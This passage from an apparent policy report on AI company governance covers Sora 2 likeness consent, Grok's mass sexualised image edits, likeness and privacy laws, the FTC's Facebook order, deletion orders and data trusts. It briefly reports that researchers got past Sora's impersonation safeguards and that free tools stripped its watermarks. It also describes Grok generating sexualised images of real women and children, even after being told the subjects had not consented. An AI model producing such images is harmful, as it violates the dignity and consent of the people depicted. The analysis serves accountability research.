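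Dead people had no such protection, so users could depict historical figures without asking anyone, and many made degrading videos of Martin Luther King Jr. On October 16, OpenAI and King's family announced that OpenAI would block "disrespectful depictions" of King while it worked on better safeguards (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2025, *OpenAI accused of ‘consistent and dangerous pattern’ rushing product to market*). OpenAI also let representatives of other dead people ask it to exclude them. Rosenberg, in *Forgiveness Before Permission*, objects that this leaves families to search the internet for misuse and then ask for help, when OpenAI could have prevented it.

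The case of Bryan Cranston, star of the television series *Breaking Bad*, was more damaging to the consent feature. He was alive and had not opted in, yet the model produced videos of him. On October 20 OpenAI announced stronger protections with Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several talent agencies. It had changed its rules twice in three weeks, both times for people backed by an estate or a union. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said this was "all well and good if you're famous".

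Branch also wrote Public Citizen's *Urgent Demand for the Immediate Withdrawal of Sora 2 Video Generation Model* (2025), a letter to Sam Altman dated November 10. It asked OpenAI to take the model off its app and website and to stop supplying it to other companies. According to the letter, researchers got past the safeguards against impersonation within 24 hours of launch, and free online tools could remove the watermark in under four minutes.

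The letter relies largely on press reports, and the indefinite suspension it demanded would have ended harmless uses too. But its strongest example is a problem that OpenAI could not have solved with a better nudity filter. Some women had agreed to appear in other people's videos, and strangers used their cameos to make fetish videos about subjects such as pregnancy and inflation. The women had not agreed to that, and the videos did not trigger the nudity filters because they contained no nudity.

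OpenAI kept Sora 2 running and added controls. *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards on likeness & teens* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that by March 2026 users could see, delete or report any video containing their character (formerly called a cameo), including other people's unpublished drafts. A stricter setting limited embarrassing scenes and major changes to a person's appearance. OpenAI also blocked videos of public figures unless they had set up characters themselves.

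Access to drafts was probably the most useful control, because it let people find a misuse before it spread. But OpenAI also loosened its launch restriction on uploading photographs of real people, and by March users could animate pictures of friends and family if they attested that everyone shown had consented. OpenAI did not ask the people in the photographs for their consent, though it applied stricter filters and compulsory watermarks to these videos.

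Mitchell's article appeared on March 24, the day OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. The company wanted to narrow its focus and save scarce computing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), so the closure was not a concession to Public Citizen. The app and website shut down on April 26. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set September 24, 2026 as the end date for the API, which other companies used to build on the model.

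Closing Sora did not remove the videos that people had already copied elsewhere. Field (2026) reported in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* that civil society groups complained the closure left victims without redress. OpenAI also plans to permanently delete the data associated with users' accounts after any final export period. This would protect users' privacy but could destroy the records that would show who made a particular video. None of Sora's likeness controls got past the first step of the maturity scale, because OpenAI could change them at will and no outsider had to check them.

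### Grok's image edits

Grok, xAI's chatbot, had far weaker protections. It has a public account on X, xAI's social network. Users could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the result publicly. The person in the photograph had no settings to adjust and gave no consent.

Demand for Grok's images surged on December 31, 2025, after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. Many showed real women, and some showed children, in underwear or sexual poses. The table compares two estimates of the scale, as described by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* and by The Decoder in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

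| | The New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Total images | 4.4 million, from December 31 to January 8 | About 4.6 million, from December 29 to January 8 |
| Images examined | 525,000 | A random sample of 20,000 |
| Method | One AI model looked for women and another for sexual content, and reporters checked a selection | AI-assisted sorting that counted sexual poses, underwear and swimwear |
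| Share sexualised | At least 41%, counting women only | 65%, counting men, women and children |
| Estimate | 1.8 million | 3.0 million, including about 23,000 of children |

The Center, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, found 101 sexualised images of apparent children in its sample. Each sampled image represented about 231 in the total, so

101 × 231 ≈ 23,300.

Chance variation in such a small count gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, even if the Center classified every image correctly. Vergnolle (2026) writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, a firmer claim than the data support. The Center counted sexualised images of people who looked like children, and some of those may not meet the legal definition of abuse material.

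The Center is not a neutral party, because Musk sued it in 2023 over earlier research. But the Times did its own count, using a different method and a narrower definition, and still found well over a million sexualised images. Neither estimate shows how many of the people pictured were real or had objected.

xAI's response came in steps. On January 8 it limited image-making on X to paying users, which greatly reduced the volume. On January 14 X announced that Grok's account would stop putting real people in bikinis, underwear or other revealing clothes. Associated Press' *European Union opens investigation into Musk's AI chatbot Grok over sexual deepfakes* reports that this applied only in places where such images were illegal. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly refused bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that Grok's separate app and website still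 made sexual images.

Later checks found more gaps. Reuters' *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* describes an earlier test in which Grok made sexualised images even after being told the people shown had not consented. In June 2026 Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still available on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). In its stock-market filing, SpaceX put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million.

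### What regulators have done about Grok

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, was among the first to act, opening an investigation of X on January 12 under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue (Ofcom, 2026). By October it had used its formal powers to gather evidence on how X assessed risks and handled complaints, but had not issued even a provisional decision. According to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, the UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, also opened an investigation.

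Ofcom cannot investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service, because the act does not fully cover chatbots. It has still persuaded xAI to make some changes. Ofcom reports that xAI blocked the service from making or showing images of real people in revealing clothes, and later stopped UK users from viewing or generating pornography with its image tool. No order requires these changes, so xAI could presumably reverse them.

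The European Commission opened its own case later in January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover. The case covers Grok only as part of X. It has no deadline and was still undecided in early December. The act requires X to assess the risks its service creates, but Vergnolle found that none of its three annual reports mentioned Grok. One report rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". X chose what to include in its own assessment, and the safety frameworks of frontier AI companies have the same weakness.

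American cases rely mainly on consumer protection law. On November 23, 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies over sexualized images, including SpaceX, X and xAI, which now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, reports that Virginia accuses them of removing standard safeguards to win users and of making misleading statements in January about having fixed the problem. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation, an order against further violations, and any profits from them. The company replied that it had promptly tightened its protections and that people who try to make such material should be prosecuted.

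As in the earlier state suits against OpenAI, the claims depend largely on what the companies told the public, so X's voluntary announcement about bikini images gave the states something to enforce. Victims have also sued xAI. In July 2026, xAI sued a user over Grok images (Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn, *csam*). Users who make abuse images should be held legally responsible, but suing them one at a time does not fix a tool that produced the images on request.

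Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects American websites from liability for what others post. X may have a weaker claim to that protection than most platforms, because Grok produced these images itself and posted them from its own account. No higher court has settled how Section 230 applies to generated images.

### What the law offers the person shown

Most American states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people sue over the commercial use of their name or image without permission. Its scope varies by state. Newer laws address imitations more directly.

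| Law | What it covers | Status | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (US) | Nude or sexual images published without consent, real or AI-made | In force, with a removal duty for platforms since May 19, 2026 | Federal prosecutors and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |
| NO FAKES Act (US) | Realistic digital copies of a person's voice or appearance | A bill, reintroduced in April 2025 | As drafted, the person copied |
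| ELVIS Act (Tennessee) | Unauthorised use of a person's name, image or voice, and tools made mainly for that purpose | In force since July 2024 | The person, and in some cases a musician's record company |
| Biometric Information Privacy Act (Illinois) | Collecting face scans, voiceprints or fingerprints without written consent | In force since 2008 | Anyone whose data a company collected |
| Danish copyright amendment | Realistic imitations of a person's face, body or voice | Proposed in 2025, with a planned start of March 31, 2026 | As proposed, the person imitated |
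| EU labelling rules | Undisclosed deepfakes and unmarked AI output | In force since August 2, 2026 | National authorities and the EU's AI Office |
| EU ban on undressing tools | AI systems that make intimate images of real people without consent | In force since December 2, 2026 | The same authorities, and individuals through the courts |

The TAKE IT DOWN Act sets the clearest removal deadline. A person sends the platform a signed notice that identifies the image, gives contact details and states a good-faith belief that the image is nonconsensual. According to National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026), the platform must remove the image within 48 hours of the notice and make reasonable efforts to find known copies. If the platform fails to do so, the person can complain to the FTC, which can seek up to $53,088 per violation. The act does not let the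 victim sue the platform for ignoring a notice, so enforcement depends on whether the FTC pursues the case.

Much of what Grok posted in January would probably fall outside the Take It Down Act. The act covers nudity and sexual conduct, and an ordinary swimsuit photograph would likely not qualify, according to National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026). The removal duty applies to services that mainly provide a forum for users' content. X fits that description, but the operator of a standalone image generator could argue that it provides no such forum.

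Tennessee passed the ELVIS Act in 2024, a year after an anonymous producer released a song with AI imitations of Drake and The Weeknd. The act extended an existing right over name and image to cover voice, and it protects ordinary people as well as singers. Companies can also be held liable for supplying a tool whose main purpose is to imitate particular people without permission. Chatbots and video generators have many other uses, so their makers have a good defence against claims under that part of the act.

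The NO FAKES bill would create a similar right nationwide, lasting up to 70 years after death, and require platforms to remove copies when notified. OpenAI endorsed the bill in its joint statement with Cranston, but Congress had not passed it by the end of 2025. Denmark's proposal would use copyright law to give everyone control over realistic imitations of themselves, with exceptions for satire and parody. It would help people depicted in deepfakes that are neither sexual nor commercial, such as a teacher whose pupils fake a recording of them saying something racist.

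Europe's labelling rules require people to disclose deepfakes and require AI-generated output to carry machine-readable marks. Systems on the market before August 2 had until December 2 to add the marks, according to Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. The maximum fine is the same as under the rules for general-purpose models.

The EU's ban on undressing tools goes further than any American federal law because it applies to the system as well as the image. It covers tools built for this purpose and general tools sold without reasonable measures to prevent such use, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover. People can complain to the authorities or go to court themselves, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*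 (2026) reports.

It is too early to know whether the ban works. On the day it took effect, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they were keeping undressing apps off their services. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* reports that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible that day, and that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the regulators to enforce the AI Act.

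### A million people in Illinois

The Illinois biometric law carries the largest potential bill. A company must tell people in writing that it is collecting a scan of their face geometry or a voiceprint, and must get a written release first. Anyone whose data it takes without one can sue without proving further harm. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. If a generator negligently scanned a million people in Illinois, about one resident in thirteen, the total would be

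1,000,000 × $1,000 = $1 billion,

or $5 billion if it acted recklessly. Even the smaller figure is a thousand times California's maximum for one breach of its frontier AI safety law.

Illinois's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that each scan was a separate violation of the state's biometric privacy law, which exposed the restaurant chain White Castle to an estimated $17 billion in damages over its employees' fingerprints. Under a 2024 amendment, a person can recover damages only once, however often a company scans them in the same way.

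Payments are usually lower because companies settle. Facebook paid $650 million in 2021 over face-tagging software that suggested names for people in photographs. About 1.6 million people claimed a share, or roughly $400 each before legal fees.

A plaintiff suing the maker of an image generator would also have to prove that the company collected biometric data. An ordinary photograph does not count under the Illinois law, although courts have let people sue over face scans taken from photographs. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled for Meta because its numerical "face signatures" of people who did not use Facebook could not identify them. The maker of an image generator might escape liability on the same ground if its system altered a face without identifying the person. The law covers a cameo-style identity check more easily, but the company can ask for a release while the user is recording.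 The person in an uploaded photograph is less likely to have signed a release but also has a weaker claim.

### Permission first or removal on request

An opt-in rule lets a company use a person's likeness only after they agree, while an opt-out rule lets it do so until they object. Under either rule, the company can check requests before making an image or wait for complaints. As Cranston found, an opt-in rule is of little use without prior checks.

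The main argument for prior checks is that removal is too slow. Grok averaged about 490,000 images a day during the January surge, so in the 48 hours that the TAKE IT DOWN Act gives a platform to remove one image, it would have posted nearly a million more. Someone who must find each image and send a signed notice cannot keep up. Prior checks also help people who don't know that an image exists.

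Opt-in rules that required permission for every depiction of a real person would let politicians block satire of themselves and families veto unflattering films about the dead. To protect such speech, Tennessee's law and the NO FAKES bill include exceptions for uses such as news, commentary and parody. A judge can apply those exceptions after seeing the whole video and its context, but a filter has to work within seconds, often from one sentence and a photograph, so a cautious company will block a good deal of lawful satire.

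Filters also block images they should allow. OpenAI's tool for spotting children missed 34 of 1,589 realistic images of children and wrongly flagged 36 of 1,370 realistic images of adults. Strict filters still make sense for sexual content, because producing a sexual image of a child is a grave harm and wrongly blocking an adult's picture is only a nuisance. The case for strict filters is weaker for a cartoonish video of a president.

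Removal on request raises free-speech problems. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told the newsletter Indicator that the TAKE IT DOWN Act encourages platforms to "shoot first, ask questions never", according to The Straits Times' *US enforces law to crack down on sexual deepfakes* (2026). She fears that people will use the act against trans people, sex workers whose content is consensual, and political speech the administration dislikes. The act's incentives support her concern, since a platform risks $53,088 for leaving up an image it should have removed but faces no liability for removing a lawful one in good faith.

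Supporters can reasonably argue that the act should deter most casual abuse, because it covers only intimate images and requires a signed statement. But it sets no specific penalty for a false request and gives the person who posted the image no right to appeal. Adding a penalty and a right to appeal would reduce the danger of false requests without slowing down genuine removals.

Bans on tools are harder to defend, because the same software can make a fake nude of a stranger and edit a holiday photograph. Minnesota passed a law against "nudification" technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it as unconstitutional. Masnick, in *nudify*, has no sympathy for Musk or the apps but thinks xAI is right that the law is far too broad. In 2020 the state's supreme court upheld a ban on sharing real intimate images without consent, so American courts can accept limits in this area when lawmakers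 draft them narrowly. The EU's test of reasonable safety measures is easier to defend, since a company can comply and keep selling a general image tool.

Requiring permission and prior checks is the better rule for sexual images of identifiable people, because such images rarely contribute to public debate and removal comes too late. The same rule suits realistic copies of private people's voices, which criminals use to impersonate relatives and ask for money. For satire and commentary about public figures, removal on request is probably the less harmful rule, provided a person reviews disputed cases.

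Images like most of those Grok generated in January fall between these categories. The EU wrote its ban after that scandal, but it covers "intimate parts" and "sexually explicit activities", so a picture that puts a real woman in a bikini may still be legal. The Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines for the ban until January 8, 2027.

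## Personal data: privacy committees, outside assessors and deletion orders

Users can't see what an AI company does with their private conversations, because it happens on the company's own computers. They therefore have less to show a regulator than someone whose face appears in a fake video, who at least has the video.

The companies hold much more than the text of chats. People upload contracts, medical results and family photographs. Memory features store notes about a user, such as a diagnosis or a child's name, so that the chatbot can use them months later. ChatGPT users who delete a conversation must separately delete any memory saved from it. Companies also keep records for safety checks. Anthropic's 2025 rules allow it to keep a chat for up to two years if its software flags the chat as a breach of its usage policy.

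Lawsuits can override a user's deletions. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge hearing The New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted, and the duty lasted until late September. A later order required OpenAI to give the other side's lawyers 20 million chats with identifying details removed. The users were not parties to the case, and the judge denied one user's request to join it.

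### Retention, training and advertising rules

The table covers the consumer version of each product. Business customers usually get better terms. OpenAI, for example, does not train on business customers' content by default.

| Company | Trains on chats? | How long it keeps them | Advertising | Rules as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with legal and security exceptions | Ads on free and cheaper plans, chosen partly by what the user discusses | February to July 2026 |
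| Anthropic | Yes, unless the user opts out | Five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days | None in Claude | September 2025, and February 2026 for advertising |
| Google | Yes, unless the user turns off saved activity | 18 months by default, and up to three years for chats that human reviewers read | Gemini chats not used to choose ads | 2025 |
| Meta | Yes, though users in Europe can object | As long as Meta considers necessary | Chats with Meta AI help choose ads, except in the EU, the UK and South Korea | December 2025 |
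| xAI | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | Musk has announced plans for ads in Grok's answers | August 2025 |

Opting out does not apply retroactively. Under Anthropic's terms, for example, deleting a conversation keeps it out of future training but does not undo past training. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, OpenAI's July 2026 privacy policy similarly lets the company keep chat content that it de-identified for training before the user requested deletion.

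Companies can change their rules on personal data within weeks. Until August 2025, Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if users opted in. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, records that the company switched to training on chats unless users opted out, with about four weeks' notice. For people who left the new setting on, the retention period rose from 30 days to five years. Anthropic applied the change only to new or resumed chats.

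American law gives users some protection when a company breaks its own published rules. The FTC can treat a false privacy promise as deception, and in 2024 it warned that quietly rewriting terms to cover data collected earlier may also be illegal. Because an outsider can enforce the rules, they are on the fourth step of the maturity scale. But general federal law doesn't stop a company from announcing weaker protections for data it collects later.

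### The 2019 order on Facebook

The FTC went much further with Facebook, now Meta, and made it restructure part of its board around privacy. In 2012 Facebook signed a consent order, a settlement that binds a company to stated conduct for years, over charges that it had misled users about who could see their data. In 2018 the press revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained the data of as many as 87 million users through a personality quiz. The FTC concluded that Facebook had violated the order. In July 2019 the commissioners voted 3 to 2 for a new 20-year settlement with a $5 billion penalty, about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue. A federal judge approved it in April 2020.

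The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) requires an independent privacy committee of the board that meets at least four times a year. Management must brief the committee every quarter on the privacy programme and any serious risks. A second committee of independent directors nominates candidates for the board and decides who is independent and qualified enough to join the privacy committee. The board can appoint or remove privacy committee members only on the second committee's recommendation.

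Stockholders can dismiss a director over good-faith work on the privacy committee only with two-thirds of all votes. (FTC (2019) described this in its press release as a supermajority of the board, but the order refers to voting power.) Mark Zuckerberg had about 61% in 2025, so he would need support from

(66.7 − 61) ÷ 39 ≈ 15%

of the other votes. That is a real obstacle, but it covers only dismissal. Chopra (2019), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, pointed out that Zuckerberg could vote not to keep a director at the next election. He could also do the same to members of the nominating committee.

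Zuckerberg and the company's compliance officers must each certify to the FTC every quarter that the privacy programme complies with the order, and every year that the company complies with the whole order. A knowingly false certificate can bring criminal penalties. The order lets Zuckerberg rely on his own knowledge, statements from staff and summaries of privacy reviews, so he could sign honestly if nobody had told him about a problem.

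An outside assessor examines the programme every two years. Facebook chooses the assessor, but the privacy committee and the FTC must approve the choice, and the company can't remove the assessor without the committee's agreement. The assessor meets the committee every quarter, partly without managers present, and sends its reports to the FTC. Its findings must not rest mainly on what management tells it. METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report relied largely on the company's answers, so it would not have met that standard.

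### The argument over the order

Chopra's main objection was that the order made Facebook document a new product's risks and the safeguards it had rejected, but still let it launch the product. Chopra compared this to ordering carmakers to write down the pros and cons of seat belts instead of installing them. The privacy committee could not veto management decisions, and its members owed their duty to shareholders, not users. Hiring an outside assessor did not guarantee compliance either, since PricewaterhouseCoopers had been assessing Facebook's privacy practices under the 2012 order while the violations took place.

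Simons, Phillips and Wilson (2019), in *Statement of Chairman Joe Simons*, defended the settlement for the majority. They argued that the committee, the chief executive, the compliance officers, the assessor and the FTC itself formed five overlapping checks, which made it likely that someone would spot a problem. They also doubted that a court would have ordered any change to the board, because the FTC could not show that Facebook's board structure was illegal. The largest civil penalty a court had awarded in a litigated FTC consumer case was $168 million.

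The majority was probably right about what it could have won in court, but that does not address Chopra's point about the committee. Meta's privacy committee can question managers, approve the assessor, and approve or remove the compliance officers, but it cannot block a product, whereas OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release. If a company adopted the Facebook model for its chat data today, its directors would be better informed, but the company would face no new limits on how it could use the data.

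### How the order has worked

The clearest results came from the assessor, the consulting firm Protiviti, which reported in July 2021 on the programme's first six months. According to the FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order*, Protiviti found the foundations in place but judged that "substantial additional work is required". The public version redacts most of the details.

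In May 2023 the FTC used those findings to accuse Meta of failing to run an effective privacy programme. It also alleged that Meta had let some apps keep receiving data after users stopped using them, and that coding errors in Messenger Kids had let children talk to people their parents had not approved. Nearly all of that conduct came before the new order took effect in April 2020, so it is weak evidence about the privacy committee. The criticism of the programme is better evidence, although six months is a short time to judge it.

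The FTC proposed two restrictions on Meta that would matter to any AI company. Meta could use data collected from people under 18 only to provide the service and keep it secure. It could not make money from the data or use it to improve its own models, even after those users turned 18. Meta also could not launch any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy programme had no material gaps. The second rule would have given the assessor the power to delay launches as well as report problems.

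Neither remedy had taken effect by December 2026. Meta (2024) responded that the FTC had no authority to rewrite the settlement. A federal appeals court revived Meta's challenge in May 2025 because the 2020 settlement gave the district court jurisdiction (MLex, 2025, *Meta’s US constitutional challenge to reopening 2020 privacy settlement gets revived*). That August the FTC paused its proceeding (Hughes, 2025, *FTC pauses administrative case against Meta as court decides agency's authority*). The government still argues that Meta settled knowing the commission could modify its own orders. On November 12, 2026, Meta's lawyer told the judge that only the court controls the settlement (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*). The FTC will find it hard to strengthen a 20-year order if every change takes more than three years of litigation.

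Stockholders brought an oversight suit that also alleged the board had overpaid the FTC to spare Zuckerberg from being named personally. The directors settled on the second day of trial in July 2025, reportedly for $190 million, so no judge decided whether the allegation was true. Chopra had made a related complaint on the public's behalf, that the FTC settlement released officers and directors and that the majority cited no deposition of Zuckerberg.

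States have since won far more money. In October 2026, after a jury found that Meta had committed more than 43 million violations, a New Mexico judge ordered the company to pay $25 billion for misleading users about their data, or at most about $580 a violation. The judge found that state law would have justified more than $219 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico*. Meta had argued for no more than $3.4 billion, according to Associated Press' *Meta Ordered to Pay New Mexico $25 Billion for Deceiving Users* (2026). It will appeal, and a higher court could easily cut the total. Six other states settled similar claims for $459 million.

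In August 2026 a federal judge approved a settlement with Meta over alleged harms to children. It improves on the assessor's role under the 2019 order. According to Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children* (2026), Meta and a committee of states will choose the auditor together, and the auditor will publish summaries of its reports. Under the 2019 order, the public learned what the assessor had found only because the FTC brought a new case. The settlement gives individual users no right to sue over a breach.

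### Deletion orders

A deletion order requires a company to destroy wrongly obtained data and the models trained on it, whereas a fine lets the company keep what it built. The FTC's best-known deletion order was against Everalbum, whose app Ever stored people's photographs. The company told users it would not apply face recognition unless they turned it on, but for most of them it was on by default until April 2019 and they could not turn it off. Everalbum also kept the photographs of people who had deactivated their accounts. It used millions of faces from users' pictures to develop face-recognition software, which it sold to businesses.

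Under the 2021 settlement, Everalbum paid no fine but had to delete the photographs from deactivated accounts, the numerical face data it had made without consent, and any face-recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. The FTC used the remedy again in 2022 against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over a diet app that collected children's data without their parents' consent. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete images and algorithms from a face-recognition system that had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

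These orders are at the highest level of the maturity scale for small, specialised models. Each came from a settlement, so no court has had to decide whether the FTC could impose the remedy on a company that contested it.

### Whether a company could delete a frontier model

How much training a company would have to repeat to remove unlawful data from a large general model depends mainly on when the data entered training. Companies first train a model on a very large amount of text, then refine it on much smaller sets of examples, which may include users' chats. They save versions along the way. If a training run lasts 100 days and the company used unlawful chats only in the last ten, it could go back to the version from day 90 and repeat a tenth of the work. If it used the chats from the first day, it would have to start again.

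Companies would much prefer to remove the influence of the data from the finished model, a technique called machine unlearning. It is not yet reliable enough for a regulator to accept without checking. In 2024 Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested methods designed to make a model forget material while keeping its other abilities, and found that the models retained about 21% of that material. When the researchers compressed the models by storing their numbers less precisely, a routine way to make a model cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83%, because the methods had mostly hidden the knowledge instead of removing it.

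Delay is a bigger problem. The order against Everalbum came about two years after the conduct ended, and a frontier company would have replaced its model several times in that period. An order against the old model would destroy something the company no longer sold, unless it also covered successors trained on the old model's output. A company also cannot recall a model once it has released the files for anyone to download, as Meta has done with its Llama models.

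A judge would also hesitate to switch off a service that hospitals and businesses use every day because of a small part of its training data. In its 2025 copyright settlement, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated book files it had downloaded, but it kept its models. That suggests a case over personal data would probably end similarly. A deletion order is still a credible threat against a model refined on a known set of chats, if the company has to keep records of which chats it used and a copy of the model from before it used them. No one currently requires those records for this purpose. Without them, a rule that keeps the data out of training, like the one the FTC proposed for minors' data, would do more good than a deletion order.

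### Data trusts and data fiduciaries

One person who opts out of training has no bargaining power, because the company loses almost nothing. A data trust would pool many people's data rights under a trustee with a legal duty to act for them. Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence set out an influential version in 2019. A trustee for chatbot users could refuse to let their data be used for training, insist on shorter retention, demand deletion for all members at once, bargain for payment, or sue.

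Pilots of data trusts have been small and mostly unconnected to AI companies. In 2019 Britain's Open Data Institute tested the idea with data on the illegal wildlife trade, food waste and city services in Greenwich. The Data Trusts Initiative, based in Cambridge, later funded projects on patients' medical records, Scottish babies and their families, and the fishing town of Brixham. In Toronto, a Google sister company proposed a trust for data from a planned smart neighbourhood, but critics distrusted the plan and the company abandoned the project in 2020. Since 2023, EU rules have barred data intermediaries from using the data they handle for their own purposes. The rules give these bodies a legal basis but do not require AI companies to deal with them.

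The main objection to data trusts is that a trustee can refuse on members' behalf only if the law gives members a right to refuse, and in most of the United States they have only the settings the company chooses to offer. Trusts also need funding, and one funded by the companies would soon look like the assessors Chopra distrusted. Members' conversations can contain data about people who never joined the trust, such as a sick friend. In Europe, where the legal rights are stronger, lawyers disagree about how far a person can hand them to someone else.

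A data fiduciary rule would let a company keep its users' data but require it to act loyally toward them, as doctors must toward patients and lawyers toward clients. Jack Balkin, a Yale law professor, has promoted the idea since the mid-2010s. The Data Care Act, a Senate bill introduced several times but never passed, would bar online companies from using personal data in ways that benefit the companies at users' expense.

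Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised the idea in 2019, two years before Khan became chair of the FTC. They argued that directors cannot be loyal to both users and stockholders when the company makes its money by exploiting users' attention and data. Balkin answers that companies must obey the law before they pursue profit, so a statutory duty to users would come first. That seems legally right, but judges would still have to decide what loyalty forbids, and a vague duty might let Meta use chats to choose ads if it described the ads as helpful. A rule that named the forbidden uses would be easier to enforce.

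### What European law compels

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people much of what data trusts would bargain for. A company needs a legal basis to use personal data, must explain what it does with the data, and must normally answer a request to see or delete it within a month. People can object to some uses, including training that a company justifies by its "legitimate interests". Regulators can ban a use of data and fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Data Protection Board said in December 2024 that regulators could also order a company to erase a model trained unlawfully.

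Italy's regulator was the first to act, temporarily banning OpenAI from processing Italians' data in March 2023. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks, then restored it with clearer notices, an age question and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. In November 2024 the regulator fined OpenAI €15 million, finding that it had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, as ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported.

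A Rome court suspended Italy's fine against OpenAI in March 2025 and annulled it on March 18, 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), the court held that Italy had no jurisdiction over the company, but did not clear OpenAI. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country of a company's main EU office normally leads cases that cross borders. OpenAI had no EU office when it launched ChatGPT, but by the time of the fine it had made its Irish company responsible for European users. If such a change is enough to move a case, a company can avoid a regulator by opening an office elsewhere in the EU during the investigation.

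Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the record as "one fine, zero survivors". That slightly overstates the failure, because Italy also fined Luka, maker of the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million in 2025. In the OpenAI case, a four-week ban changed the product, while a long investigation ending in a fine produced nothing.

Ireland, where Google, Meta, OpenAI and X have their main EU offices, has relied more on pressure before or during training. Meta paused plans to train on Europeans' public posts in June 2024 after the Irish regulator objected. It went ahead in May 2025 with clearer notices and an easier way to object, and a German court refused to block the training. After the Irish regulator took X to court, X agreed in 2024 to stop training Grok on posts it had collected from Europeans over about three months.

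Deletion orders have been hardest to enforce against companies with no European presence. Clearview AI, an American firm, built a face-search engine from pictures on the internet. Regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands have fined it more than €90 million in total, and several ordered it to delete data on their countries' residents. Clearview disputes that European law applies to it and had not paid by late 2025.

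## Ratings of company governance and what they measure

Few people have time to read a company's charter, safety policy and privacy terms before deciding how far to trust it, so several organisations read these documents and publish scores. The scores are useful for comparing what companies have written down, but they are a weak guide to what anyone could force a company to do.

### The AI Safety Index

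The best-known rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, issues a new edition about every six months. The Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing.

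The institute's staff gathered evidence until June 3, 2026, from company documents, press reports, benchmark results and a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew. Written descriptions defined each grade, but the experts could weigh the indicators as they saw fit. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged them within each domain, and averaged the six domain scores into an overall score.

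| Company | Overall | Governance and Accountability | Whistleblowing policy, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C- | 5.6 |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | 4.7 |
| Z.ai (China) | D- (0.88) | F | 0.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- (0.87) | D- | 0.5 |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek (China) | F (0.47) | F | 0.0 |
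| Mistral (France) | F (0.33) | F | 0.5 |

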